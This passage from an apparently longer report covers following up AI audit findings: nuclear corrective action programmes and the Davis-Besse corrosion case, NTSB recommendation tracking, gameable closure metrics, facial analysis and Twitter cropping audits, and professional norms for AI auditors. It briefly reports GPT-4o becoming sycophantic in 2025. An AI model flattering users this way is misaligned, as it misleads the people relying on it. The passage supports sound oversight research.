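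Auditors should compare each exception with the original standard. Suppose a firm's rule is that no more than 1% of known attacks may get past a model's safeguards, and each of the next five releases gets an exception that raises the limit by a fifth. The limit rises to 1.2%, 1.44%, 1.73%, 2.07% and finally 2.49%. An auditor who compares each release with the previous one will see five modest increases, all with signed approvals. If the firm's register of exceptions also shows the original 1%, the auditor will see that the firm now allows about two and a half times as many attacks through as its original rule did.

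## How an accepted finding becomes a verified repair

After a manager accepts a finding, someone still has to repair the system and check that the repair works. These steps are easy to neglect because the argument about the finding is over and the engineers have newer problems.

### Corrective action programmes in nuclear plants

American nuclear plants manage this step with a corrective action programme, which logs each problem, ranks it, assigns an owner and a deadline, and checks the repair before closing the entry. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), a procedure for its inspectors that took effect on 1 September, sets out what a good programme does:

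1. Staff log problems at a low threshold, so that small ones get in.
2. The plant ranks each problem by the harm it has caused or could cause.
3. Staff look for the cause. For the most serious problems they must find the root cause, and they may also have to check whether the same fault exists elsewhere.
4. The plant assigns the repair and schedules it. If anyone defers or cancels the work, staff evaluate the risk and find another way to control it.
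5. After the most serious repairs, staff review whether the repair was effective, and order more work if it was not.
6. The plant closes the entry once the completed work has dealt with the original problem.

The ranking determines how much work follows. A problem in the top class gets a root cause analysis and a later check, while one that staff rank as routine may get neither.

Inspectors also look for patterns across entries. The NRC tells them to be suspicious when a plant keeps deciding to use a faulty part "as is", loosens its acceptance criteria or repeatedly issues the same work order. A department that logs no problems of its own may have set its threshold for logging them too high.

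Such a programme is expensive, and staff can lose faith in it. In February 2021 fuel overheated in a research reactor at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *NCNR Corrective Action Program Implementation* (Gahan, 2023) reports that the reactor's corrective action programme had been ineffective, and that staff had therefore come to see it as at best "a paperwork exercise". The organisation had to rebuild the programme without the resources of a power plant. A small AI firm would face a similar difficulty, and might do better to run the full procedure for its ten worst findings than a token version for all of them.

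The regulator has also reduced its checks on these programmes. Under NRC (2023), a team spent about 250 hours inspecting each plant's programme every two years. The 2026 version provides for 64 to 81 hours every three years. Inspectors still spend 90 to 110 hours a year at each site following up selected problems.

### How corrosion went unrepaired at Davis-Besse

Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio used its corrective action programme to log signs of a dangerous fault for six years before anyone found the fault. The plant's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks, it turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry acid does little harm to steel, but tests had shown that acid in solution could eat through about four inches a year.

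On 5 March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped sideways. Acid had eaten a cavity through the lid, which was more than six and a half inches thick. Only a stainless steel lining, about 0.3 inches thick on average, held back the reactor's cooling water. The lining had not been designed to do this, and if it had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose coolant.

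The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* and the owner's analysis show what had happened to the earlier warnings. Bergendahl (2002) sent the owner's analysis to the regulator in *Confirmatory Action Letter Response*, six weeks after the discovery.

| Year | What staff logged | What they did with the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-coloured acid deposits on the lid, of which they could inspect only 50–60% | Left it open for nearly three years, then closed it partly on the assumption that dry acid would not corrode the lid |
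| 1999 | Iron oxide on the filters of radiation monitors | Installed air filters, but never established where the iron came from |
| 2000 | Heavy red-brown deposits, with a recommendation for a detailed inspection | Ranked it "Routine", blamed leaking flanges and did not assess corrosion |
| 2000 | More acid on the lid, with a request to assess its effects | Ranked it "Routine" and recorded that cleaning had removed the deposits, although some remained |
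| 2001 | Frequent filter changes, with boric acid present | Wrote a plan to find the leak, but did not track it to completion |

Meanwhile, staff worked hard to treat the symptoms. Acid kept coating the air coolers inside the reactor building, and workers cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. One engineer told the NRC's task force that he requested the next cleaning as soon as the last one was finished. By then the cleaning resembled routine maintenance, and few people were asking why it was needed.

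The company had also postponed a change that would have made the lid easier to inspect. Insulation sat about two inches above the lid, and staff could reach the gap only through small drainage openings. Engineers considered cutting larger openings in 1993, but the company repeatedly deferred the work because it believed the nozzles were not yet old enough to crack. According to Bergendahl, it finally cancelled the work because it planned to replace the whole lid.

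An earlier repair should have prepared the staff for this. In 1998 boric acid corroded a valve at the plant so badly that some of its nuts went missing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Davis-Besse Leaked Reactor Cooling Water, Again* reports that the NRC waived a $55,000 fine because the owner had taken extensive corrective action. The NRC gave this credit before anyone knew whether the action had worked, and in 2000 the staff still missed the corrosion on the lid, even with the deposits in front of them.

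The assumption about dry acid was understandable, because other plants had found acid on their reactor lids without damage on this scale, and the regulator and the industry had both expected inspections to reveal a leaking nozzle in time. But the assumption affected every stage of the programme. It justified the low ranking, which made a search for the cause seem unnecessary, and it justified closing the entry without a full inspection. Someone outside the team might have noticed that the red-brown colour conflicted with the assumption, since clean boric acid is white and the colour came from rusting steel.

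The NRC fined the owner $5.45 million in 2005. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had dealt with the organisational problems behind the incident.

### How the NTSB tracks its recommendations

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. It therefore keeps a public record of each response. The table lists the main categories in the NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

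| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans an action that would comply |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly, and the board wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has completed the action |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient disagrees and further argument would not help, or it has missed the board's timeframe |
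| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has persuaded the board that the action is unnecessary or would not work |
| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation includes this one |

An internal audit team could copy most of this. The board decides the status, so a recipient cannot close its own recommendation. A recommendation stays open even when the recipient has a good plan, a rule that would have kept the 2001 plan at Davis-Besse on a list of open items. The record also shows whether a recommendation was refused or the repair was made, which a log that shows only "closed" does not.

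The share of recommendations that recipients accept depends on the counting method. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives figures between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that in 2025 the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, so 88% of those 76 were closed as acceptable.

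Other counts are less favourable. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations sent to the Federal Aviation Administration since 2000 had ended as unacceptable or superseded. A journalism centre's analysis, reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), found that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

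These figures can all be correct, because a rate based on closed recommendations leaves out those still open, and closure usually takes several years. If a firm has repaired 40 of 100 findings, refused 10 and left 50 open, it can report an acceptance rate of 80% by counting only the 50 closed findings, although it has repaired only 40% of the total. Recent recommendations also need time to be carried out. In July 2026, the NTSB complained that many of the safety gaps remained six months after it issued 50 recommendations about a mid-air collision that killed 67 people near Washington, though it credited Congress with significant progress.

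Even an acceptable closure may not prove that the danger has gone. A seaplane crashed off Washington State in 2022, killing all ten people on board, after part of its tail control came apart because a lock ring was missing. The manufacturer changed its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics take the part apart, and in April 2026 the NTSB closed its recommendation for this change, along with two others. The NTSB could confirm that the manual had changed, but someone would have to inspect aircraft to find out whether mechanics follow it.

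### Four measures of closure and how to game them

A board of directors cannot read every finding, so it needs a few numbers. The four below are useful, but a manager under pressure can improve any of them without repairing anything.

| Measure | Definition | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to closure | The time by which half of all findings are closed | Close the easy findings and ignore the rest | Include findings that are still open |
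| Share overdue | Open findings past their deadline, divided by all open findings | Extend the deadlines | Count from the original deadline |
| Share reopened | Closed findings that return within a year, divided by all closed findings | Log the returning fault as a new finding, or never look for it | Have auditors match new findings with old ones |
| Share closed by accepting the risk | Findings that a manager decides to live with, divided by all closed findings | Call a minor change a repair, or leave the finding open indefinitely | Require a signature, a reason and an expiry date |

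The first measure is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a firm closes four of its ten findings, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and leaves the other six open for more than 300 days. The median time to closure is 25 days for the four closed findings but more than 300 days for all ten, because fewer than half were closed within 300 days.

Deadlines can mislead a board just as badly. If 12 of a firm's 40 open findings are past their original deadline, 30% are overdue. A manager can cut that figure to 7.5% by extending nine of the deadlines, without fixing anything.

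All four measures should be reported separately for the most serious findings, because combined figures can hide one unrepaired safeguard among a hundred corrected documents. A low share of accepted risks is not always a good sign, because a firm that never declines a repair as too costly is probably mislabelling its decisions.

None of these measures would have exposed the report at Davis-Besse that recorded a clean lid, because the programme counted it as resolved. Auditors can catch such cases only by going back to check the repair. If they recheck 20 of 200 closed findings at random and three have not been repaired, the best estimate is that 15% of the closures, or about 30, are false. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, but even 3% would justify a larger check.

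### Whether public findings led to repairs in facial analysis

Some early evidence on AI repairs comes from an external audit. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They named the companies in the published results. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two more companies.

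| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three audited companies had improved. Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had named, still had error rates about as high as the others had before the first audit. This counts against the idea that the whole industry was improving anyway.

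The comparison is limited because there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, and with five companies, other differences between them could explain the pattern. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so it cannot show how much the software improved on other faces. Repeating the test was still worthwhile, because IBM had announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs that it had put together itself, far below the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured.

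The audit was public, so the companies had to answer to customers and journalists. Internal findings usually lack that pressure, so the firm has to set its own deadline and run its own second test.

### Twitter's audit of image cropping

Twitter's audit of its cropping software is one of the few internal AI audits that outsiders can follow from complaint to repair. From 2018 the company cropped large photographs in users' feeds around the part that a model predicted people would look at first. In September 2020 users posted photographs that each included a white person and a Black person, and showed that the cropped preview often kept the white face. Twitter replied that it had found no bias when it tested the model before launch, but acknowledged that it had more analysis to do.

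Twitter's researchers ran the cropping model on pairs of faces and measured how often it chose each one. In May 2021 the company reported an 8% departure from equal treatment in favour of women over men, and a 4% departure in favour of white over Black people. It had already begun to show ordinary photographs uncropped in its mobile apps. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's work on ethical machine learning, wrote that people should decide how to crop an image.

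The measured differences were fairly small, and Twitter could have retrained the model to reduce them. It would then have needed to keep testing the new version, on more groups than the first audit covered. Instead, Twitter showed whole pictures, so the model no longer decided how to crop them, and anyone with a phone could see that the repair had worked. A firm can do this only if it can do without the feature.

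That summer Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who could find further harms in the cropping model. The winning entry showed that the model favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned, which the company's own audit had not established. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed most of Chowdhury's team. The cropping repair did not depend on the team, but any finding that still needed the team's attention would have been left without anyone responsible for it.

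### AstraZeneca's audit and its organisational obstacles

In 2021, the drug company AstraZeneca worked with an external auditor to check its use of AI against its own ethical principles. The audit was broader than Twitter's, which examined one feature, and covered how the company governed AI as well as particular projects. *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing* (2022), by Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, describes the audit and became a chapter of Mökander's doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023). Mökander observed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent the audit.

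The main difficulties were ordinary problems of running a large company:

- Parts of the company worked independently, so it was hard to apply one standard to all of them.
- The company had to decide which systems counted as AI and belonged in the audit.
- Staff had to hear about the new requirements and change how they worked.
- It was hard to measure whether any of this improved the outcome.

Inconsistent standards, limited audit scope and unmeasured outcomes can each stop a repair. If two departments follow different standards, the same flaw can be a finding in one and acceptable in the other. If a system is outside the audit's scope, its flaws are not recorded as findings, so nobody has to close them. A company that cannot measure outcomes can record that a team attended training but cannot show that its models became safer.

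AstraZeneca paid for the research, which gave Mökander unusual access but also gives readers a reason to be careful. One company in a heavily regulated industry may not resemble a software firm, because a drug company already has people who know how to document a process and follow up on a deviation.

### Why AI repairs are harder to verify

The next round of training can undo a repair to an AI model, because training adjusts many of the model's internal numbers at once. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Sijie Yan and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "negative flip" for one form of this problem, a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. For example, an update could correct 5% of cases and break another 3%, which would raise accuracy from 90% to 92% but expose users to errors they had never seen before.

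A repair may also work only on the prompts used to test it. If auditors give engineers 200 prompts that make a model misbehave, the engineers can train the model on those prompts. To guard against this, auditors can hand over 100 and keep the rest hidden. If the repaired model fails on 2% of the prompts the engineers saw and 30% of the hidden ones, the engineers have mostly taught it the examples. They now have a reason to ask for the hidden prompts, so the auditors will need new ones for the next check.

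When a fault is rare, a short run without failures is little evidence that a repair worked, just as the shuttle's 24 safe flights were little evidence that it was safe. If a model gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 relevant conversations, a repair that did nothing would have about a 61% chance of getting through 500 of them without a failure. The team would need to test about 3,000 to cut this chance to 5%. The test conversations must also resemble real use, which is hard to arrange before release.

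The nuclear procedure depends on finding a cause, which AI engineers often cannot do. A metallurgist can cut a nozzle open and see the crack, but a large neural network's behaviour arises from billions of numbers acting together, and the engineers may know only that it changed after a certain update. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025, the company could say which changes it believed were responsible, but it dealt with the problem by restoring the previous version. This option gives AI firms an advantage over nuclear operators, who cannot return a damaged reactor lid to an earlier state. But restoring a version removes the immediate harm without explaining it, and the fault may return when the engineers try the same improvement again.

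An AI firm should therefore close a finding for a particular version of a model and keep the test that exposed the fault. Every later version would have to pass that test, and a failure would reopen the original finding instead of creating a new one. OpenAI did something similar in 2026, when it built new tests from failures in its internal use of a model for long tasks. Engineers will tune their models to any fixed set of tests over time, so auditors also need to watch the system in use and replace some of the tests each year.

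Few tools exist for this work. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 practitioners. At least 300 of the tools help auditors set standards or measure performance. Only two help them communicate results, and 13 or 14 help people press for change afterwards. The researchers sort the tools into seven stages, none of which is devoted to tracking repairs. They class the platform that Twitter used for its cropping contest as a tool for discovering harms.

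These numbers may overstate the shortage inside a firm. The catalogue consists mostly of publicly listed, English-language tools, and its last additions date from September 2023. An internal audit team can also use the engineers' existing bug tracker if it adds fields for the model version, the test that exposed the fault, the original deadline and the person who confirmed the repair.

Newer proposals concentrate on getting reports to the right people. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, calls for standard reports of AI flaws, programmes through which developers would receive them, and better ways to pass a report on to everyone it affects. The last proposal matters because a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's, so one developer can correctly close its finding while the same flaw remains open in other companies'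 systems.

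## Professional norms among AI auditors and engineers

Few people who build or audit AI systems belong to a profession in the full sense, which is an occupation whose members share standards of work, control who may join, owe a duty to the public as well as to their employers, and can lose the right to practise. Without professional rules set outside the firm, an auditor who refuses to approve a poor repair can usually cite only the firm's own rules, which the firm can rewrite.

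### How a profession strengthens a refusal

Suppose a manager needs an engineer's signature before an unsafe launch and can ask any of five engineers for it. Each has a 50% chance of refusing (all figures here are invented). The chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the manager gets a signature about 97% of the time. Replacing one engineer with someone who always refuses lowers that only to about 94%, because the manager can still ask the other four. But if a shared standard makes every engineer 95% likely to refuse, the manager succeeds only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

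The calculation treats the five decisions as independent. In a real firm, engineers who see a colleague dismissed for refusing may become less willing to refuse, so a standard works better if breaking it also carries a penalty.

Licensed engineers can lose their licences for approving unsafe work. In July 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. A change in how the walkways hung from the ceiling had roughly doubled the load on a key connection, and the engineers responsible had approved the drawings without checking it. Missouri's licensing board revoked two of the engineers' licences. A manager who asks a licensed engineer to approve something unsafe is asking them to risk their career, and the engineer can point this out without seeming disloyal.

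Licensed engineers also have a duty to the public. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, puts public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. The code thus requires engineers to report dangers, whereas whistleblower laws protect people who choose to. The duty applies whatever position the engineer holds, so it would still bind an engineer asked to put on a "management hat", as a colleague asked Thiokol's head of engineering to do on the evening before the Challenger launch.

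Many of the engineers who design aircraft, cars and rockets lack this protection because they have no licence. Most American states don't require one for engineers who work on a manufacturer's own products.

### Licensed engineers, internal auditors and AI staff

| | Licensed engineers (US) | Certified internal auditors | AI engineers and responsible AI practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Usually a degree, exams and several years' experience | Exams and experience, though people can work as internal auditors without the certificate | Whatever the employer asks for |
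| Main duty | Public safety | The organisation, through its board | The employer, plus any voluntary code |
| Who can discipline them | State licensing board | Institute of Internal Auditors | The employer |
| What they can lose | The right to practise | The certificate | The job |

Internal auditors have more recourse against managers than against directors. If the head of internal audit thinks management has accepted too much risk and cannot settle the matter with them, the institute's standards require the head to tell the board. The board then decides, and the auditor has met the standard even if the board ignores a serious danger.

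Attempts to license software engineers have made little progress. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, opposed licensing in 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013, but only 81 candidates took it over five sittings, and the boards dropped it in 2019. The association has a code of ethics and can expel members who break it, but nobody needs to be a member to work on AI.

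### AI audit standards and certificates in 2026

In 2022 AI auditors had few common rules. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues, surveyed 152 people involved in AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. The head of internal audit at a social media company said there were "literally no standards".

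Several standards and certificates have appeared since then. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Standard or certificate | Applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that develop or use AI | An AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 | Competent and impartial auditors |
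| Advanced in AI Audit, from the auditors' association ISACA (2025) | Individual auditors | An existing audit qualification and an exam |
| AI Governance Professional, from the privacy association IAPP (2024) | Individual governance staff | An exam and continuing education |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard most relevant to whether firms act on audit findings. A certified organisation must audit its AI management system at planned intervals, correct the problems auditors find, and review whether the corrections worked. But the standard applies to the management system and sets no limit on what a model may do. The organisation largely chooses its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept, so it could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. The certification Anthropic announced in January 2025 is therefore evidence about the company's procedures more than about the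 safety of any particular model.

Frontier AI makes this weakness worse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) points out that AI risk management standards predate general-purpose AI and that standards bodies update them less often than companies update their safety frameworks. A standard that takes years to revise cannot easily specify how to test a model whose abilities are a few months old.

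The individual certificates show that someone has studied the subject, which matters in a field short of people who know both AI and auditing. But no AI firm has to employ a certificate holder, and the certificate gives its holder no power over a launch. In the 2022 survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that a client or employer did not make. Of the 43 who answered a question about what they lacked, 53% said they could not require changes before a system went into use.

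When the same respondents ranked 13 possible regulations, they put a law requiring audits first and formal accreditation of auditors in the bottom three.

### Ethics staff who have to persuade

AI ethics staff have no established profession to support them, so they rely on personal influence. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly. "Everyone's like 'Oh, I want to do this'", said one interviewee. But the ethics staff could not require changes, so they looked for allies, learned who had influence on each team and tried not to take up too much of the engineers' time. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

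Ali and colleagues identified three obstacles to ethics work. Launch dates took priority, including for product managers whose promotions depended on shipping. Companies rewarded measurable results, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

A profession could help with the second obstacle by setting standards. When ethics staff introduced engineers to tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach: "Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no answer. Structural engineers can look up the load a beam must carry, and anyone who disputes the figure is disputing a published standard. Where no such standard exists for fairness, an ethics specialist who names a score is giving only a personal opinion.

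Raising problems also carried high personal risk. One interviewee, called Dave in the paper, left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he would have had to blow the whistle without protection if a serious problem surfaced close to a launch. Staff from marginalised groups often felt more pressure to speak up and faced more risk when they did.

The people interviewed may not be representative of ethics staff in general. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The sample may therefore lack staff from the most restrictive employers, and people with a complaint may have been more eager to talk.

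### Which practices need leaders' support

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American technology companies to find out which practices became routine and whether those practices changed products.

Ethics staff could start a lot of work on their own. They built reusable tests, fixed small problems and added fairness measures to the systems engineers already used to compare product versions. Release reviews were harder to establish. They were optional at first, and one interviewee recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. The reviews became compulsory only with leaders' support. Staff also relied on leaders for new posts, expensive projects such as building data sets, and backing when a fix conflicted with a product team's plans.

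Measuring a problem was much easier than getting a team to fix it. One interviewee said of a fairness measure, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Another joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

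Many of the interviewees thought their job was to supply good information and that product managers should make the decision. This is reasonable when the decision involves weighing a small harm against a useful feature, but less reasonable when the harm is severe, and a licensed engineer in that position would have a duty to refuse.

The paper's title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Ethics staff succeeded mainly when they could present a problem as a legal risk, a quality defect or a crisis. Problems they could not present in one of these ways rarely received priority, however serious.

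### What 161 studies have found

The largest review of this research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 of people who work on AI in industry.

Some work that used to depend on volunteers has become routine. In early studies, many engineers had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had often did so after a public complaint. Since 2023, studies have more often described established testing procedures, deliberate efforts to make models explainable, and specialists who document models. A few companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

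The obstacles have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 also describe a lack of expertise or training, and over 100 find the available guidelines and tools too general for the specific system. Staff in several studies feared that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Start-ups had even more trouble than large companies finding time and money for responsible AI work.

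These counts show that a complaint is common, but they give little evidence of its effects. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two conducted controlled experiments. An interviewee can explain convincingly why a firm did not act on a finding without knowing whether more training or a stricter release gate would have changed the outcome, and hundreds of similar interviews would not settle that question.

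The apparent progress is also uncertain because later studies interviewed different people from earlier ones, and companies that let researchers in may be those with progress to show. In one of the more useful studies in the review, the author interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They did see a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but the interviews recorded their perceptions rather than what their companies fixed.

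The review also includes little about frontier AI developers. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies researchers should study next. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, so they know the field well but may share its assumptions.

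A large company could produce better evidence by making release reviews compulsory in 20 randomly chosen product teams, keeping them optional in 20 others, and comparing the share of serious findings each group had repaired a year later. The experiment in Gujarat had a similar design, though its researchers had a regulator's help.

### How nuclear operators police one another

Firms can also put pressure on each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they realised that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO.

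INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how teams that include staff from other operators visit each plant and compare it with standards that often go beyond the law. INPO then gives the plant a written report and a numerical rating, and checks that it makes effective repairs. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments such as these visits, so the visitors also took ideas back to their own employers.

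The ratings work partly through embarrassment. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), described an annual meeting at which the chief executives saw how each plant had scored. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that attendance at the meeting about evaluations is compulsory. One chief executive told the publication that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less clear about its coal plants. An internal audit team rarely gets that much attention from a chief executive.

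If an operator ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take the matter to the operator's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the operator's membership, which would make insurance harder to get. As of 2007, it had never needed to do this. The evaluation reports are not public, but the industry's mutual insurer can read them.

The law also gives nuclear operators a reason to care about each other's safety. Reddy, a commentator, explains that under the Price-Anderson Act every operator must contribute if a major accident at any plant costs more than the private insurance covers. Suppose five firms each have a 1% chance per year of an accident that costs $10 billion, so each has an expected loss of $100 million a year. If they share the cost of every accident equally, $80 million of each firm's expected loss comes from its rivals' accidents and $20 million from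 its own. Each firm then has a strong reason to inspect the others but a weaker reason to prevent its own accidents, so shared liability needs to be paired with inspections.

INPO also depends on the power of the government regulator, the NRC. Rees recounts that INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner to change its management, and the company's top two executives left soon afterwards. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for the oil industry. Claims Journal reported that the commission's co-chairman said such a body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation.

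In the early 1980s a typical reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group. Operators also had other reasons to improve, such as stricter regulation after Three Mile Island and the cost of shutdowns. Peer review also has limits, since the owner of Davis-Besse was a member throughout the six years that the corrosion there went unrepaired.

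### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The nearest equivalent among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on safety practices and supports research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help when one company fixes a flaw that another company's model also has.

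| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every American operator of a commercial nuclear plant | Some of the leading AI developers |
| Inspections by peers | Regular visits to every plant | None announced |
| Ratings | A numerical rating for each plant | None announced |
| Response to an unresponsive member | Appeals to its chief executive and board, then suspension | No comparable procedure announced |
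| Link to insurance | The industry's insurer can read the reports | None announced |
| Regulator | The NRC can shut a plant | Nothing equivalent to the NRC's licensing of every plant |

The Forum can therefore spread good practice, but it has no known way to make a member act on a finding. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are fairly optimistic about such bodies. They draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and argue that voluntary initiatives can use the companies' own expertise.

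Giving the Forum INPO's powers would be difficult. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it helped that nuclear operators competed less than most firms, used almost identical technology and had few trade secrets. AI developers compete fiercely, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn things worth billions of dollars. The Forum could start with checks that reveal less, such as whether each member had closed its most serious audit findings on time. Retired staff or outside auditors could do these checks and show the results to all the members' chief executives.

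### Employees' letters as a norm in the making

AI staff have begun to act together without a professional body. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324.

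Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the letter does not ask any company to slow down immediately. The letter also does not commit its signatories to anything. Unlike a professional code, it does not tell an engineer what to do when a manager asks for a shortened safety test.

Signing it was also fairly safe. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an OpenAI statement supporting the development of such tools. A better test of solidarity is a letter that opposes what an employer may want. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes one in which nearly 1,000 staff urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use.

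The July letter may still help a norm form. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An engineer who worries in private may assume that colleagues do not share the worry. After more than a thousand of them have said publicly that they are worried, each knows that the others know this, and raising the subject at work becomes less awkward. In the example of the five signatures, this could make everyone more likely to refuse.

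Google's history shows that collective action can work but has limits. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that promise, which it could do because no outside body had adopted it as a rule.

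### How professional bodies can protect insiders

Professional rules also limit competition, and the people who write them may benefit. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in 2013 that American workers who needed a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers who did not. Better skills could explain part of that gap, but a 2015 White House review reported that most studies had not found that stricter licensing improved quality or safety. If AI auditing required an expensive licence, there would be fewer auditors and they would charge higher fees, which could leave small firms unable to hire one.

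An industry body can favour established companies in the same way. The research organisation RAND warns that overly strict security requirements for AI could create barriers for small firms. A large developer can spread the cost of a hundred-page safety report over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up might have to give up a product to pay for it. If the largest developers wrote the rules through the Frontier Model Forum, they would know enough to write good ones, but they would also have a reason to make compliance expensive.

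Nuclear power now faces a version of this dispute. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit, and that applying INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions that needed careful thought. INPO concedes that it developed around large conventional plants. The newcomers may be right that some of its rules do not suit them, but they also have a financial reason to think so. The NRC plans fewer inspections, which its chairman defends by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That defence is weaker for companies that have not joined INPO, which helps to maintain that culture.

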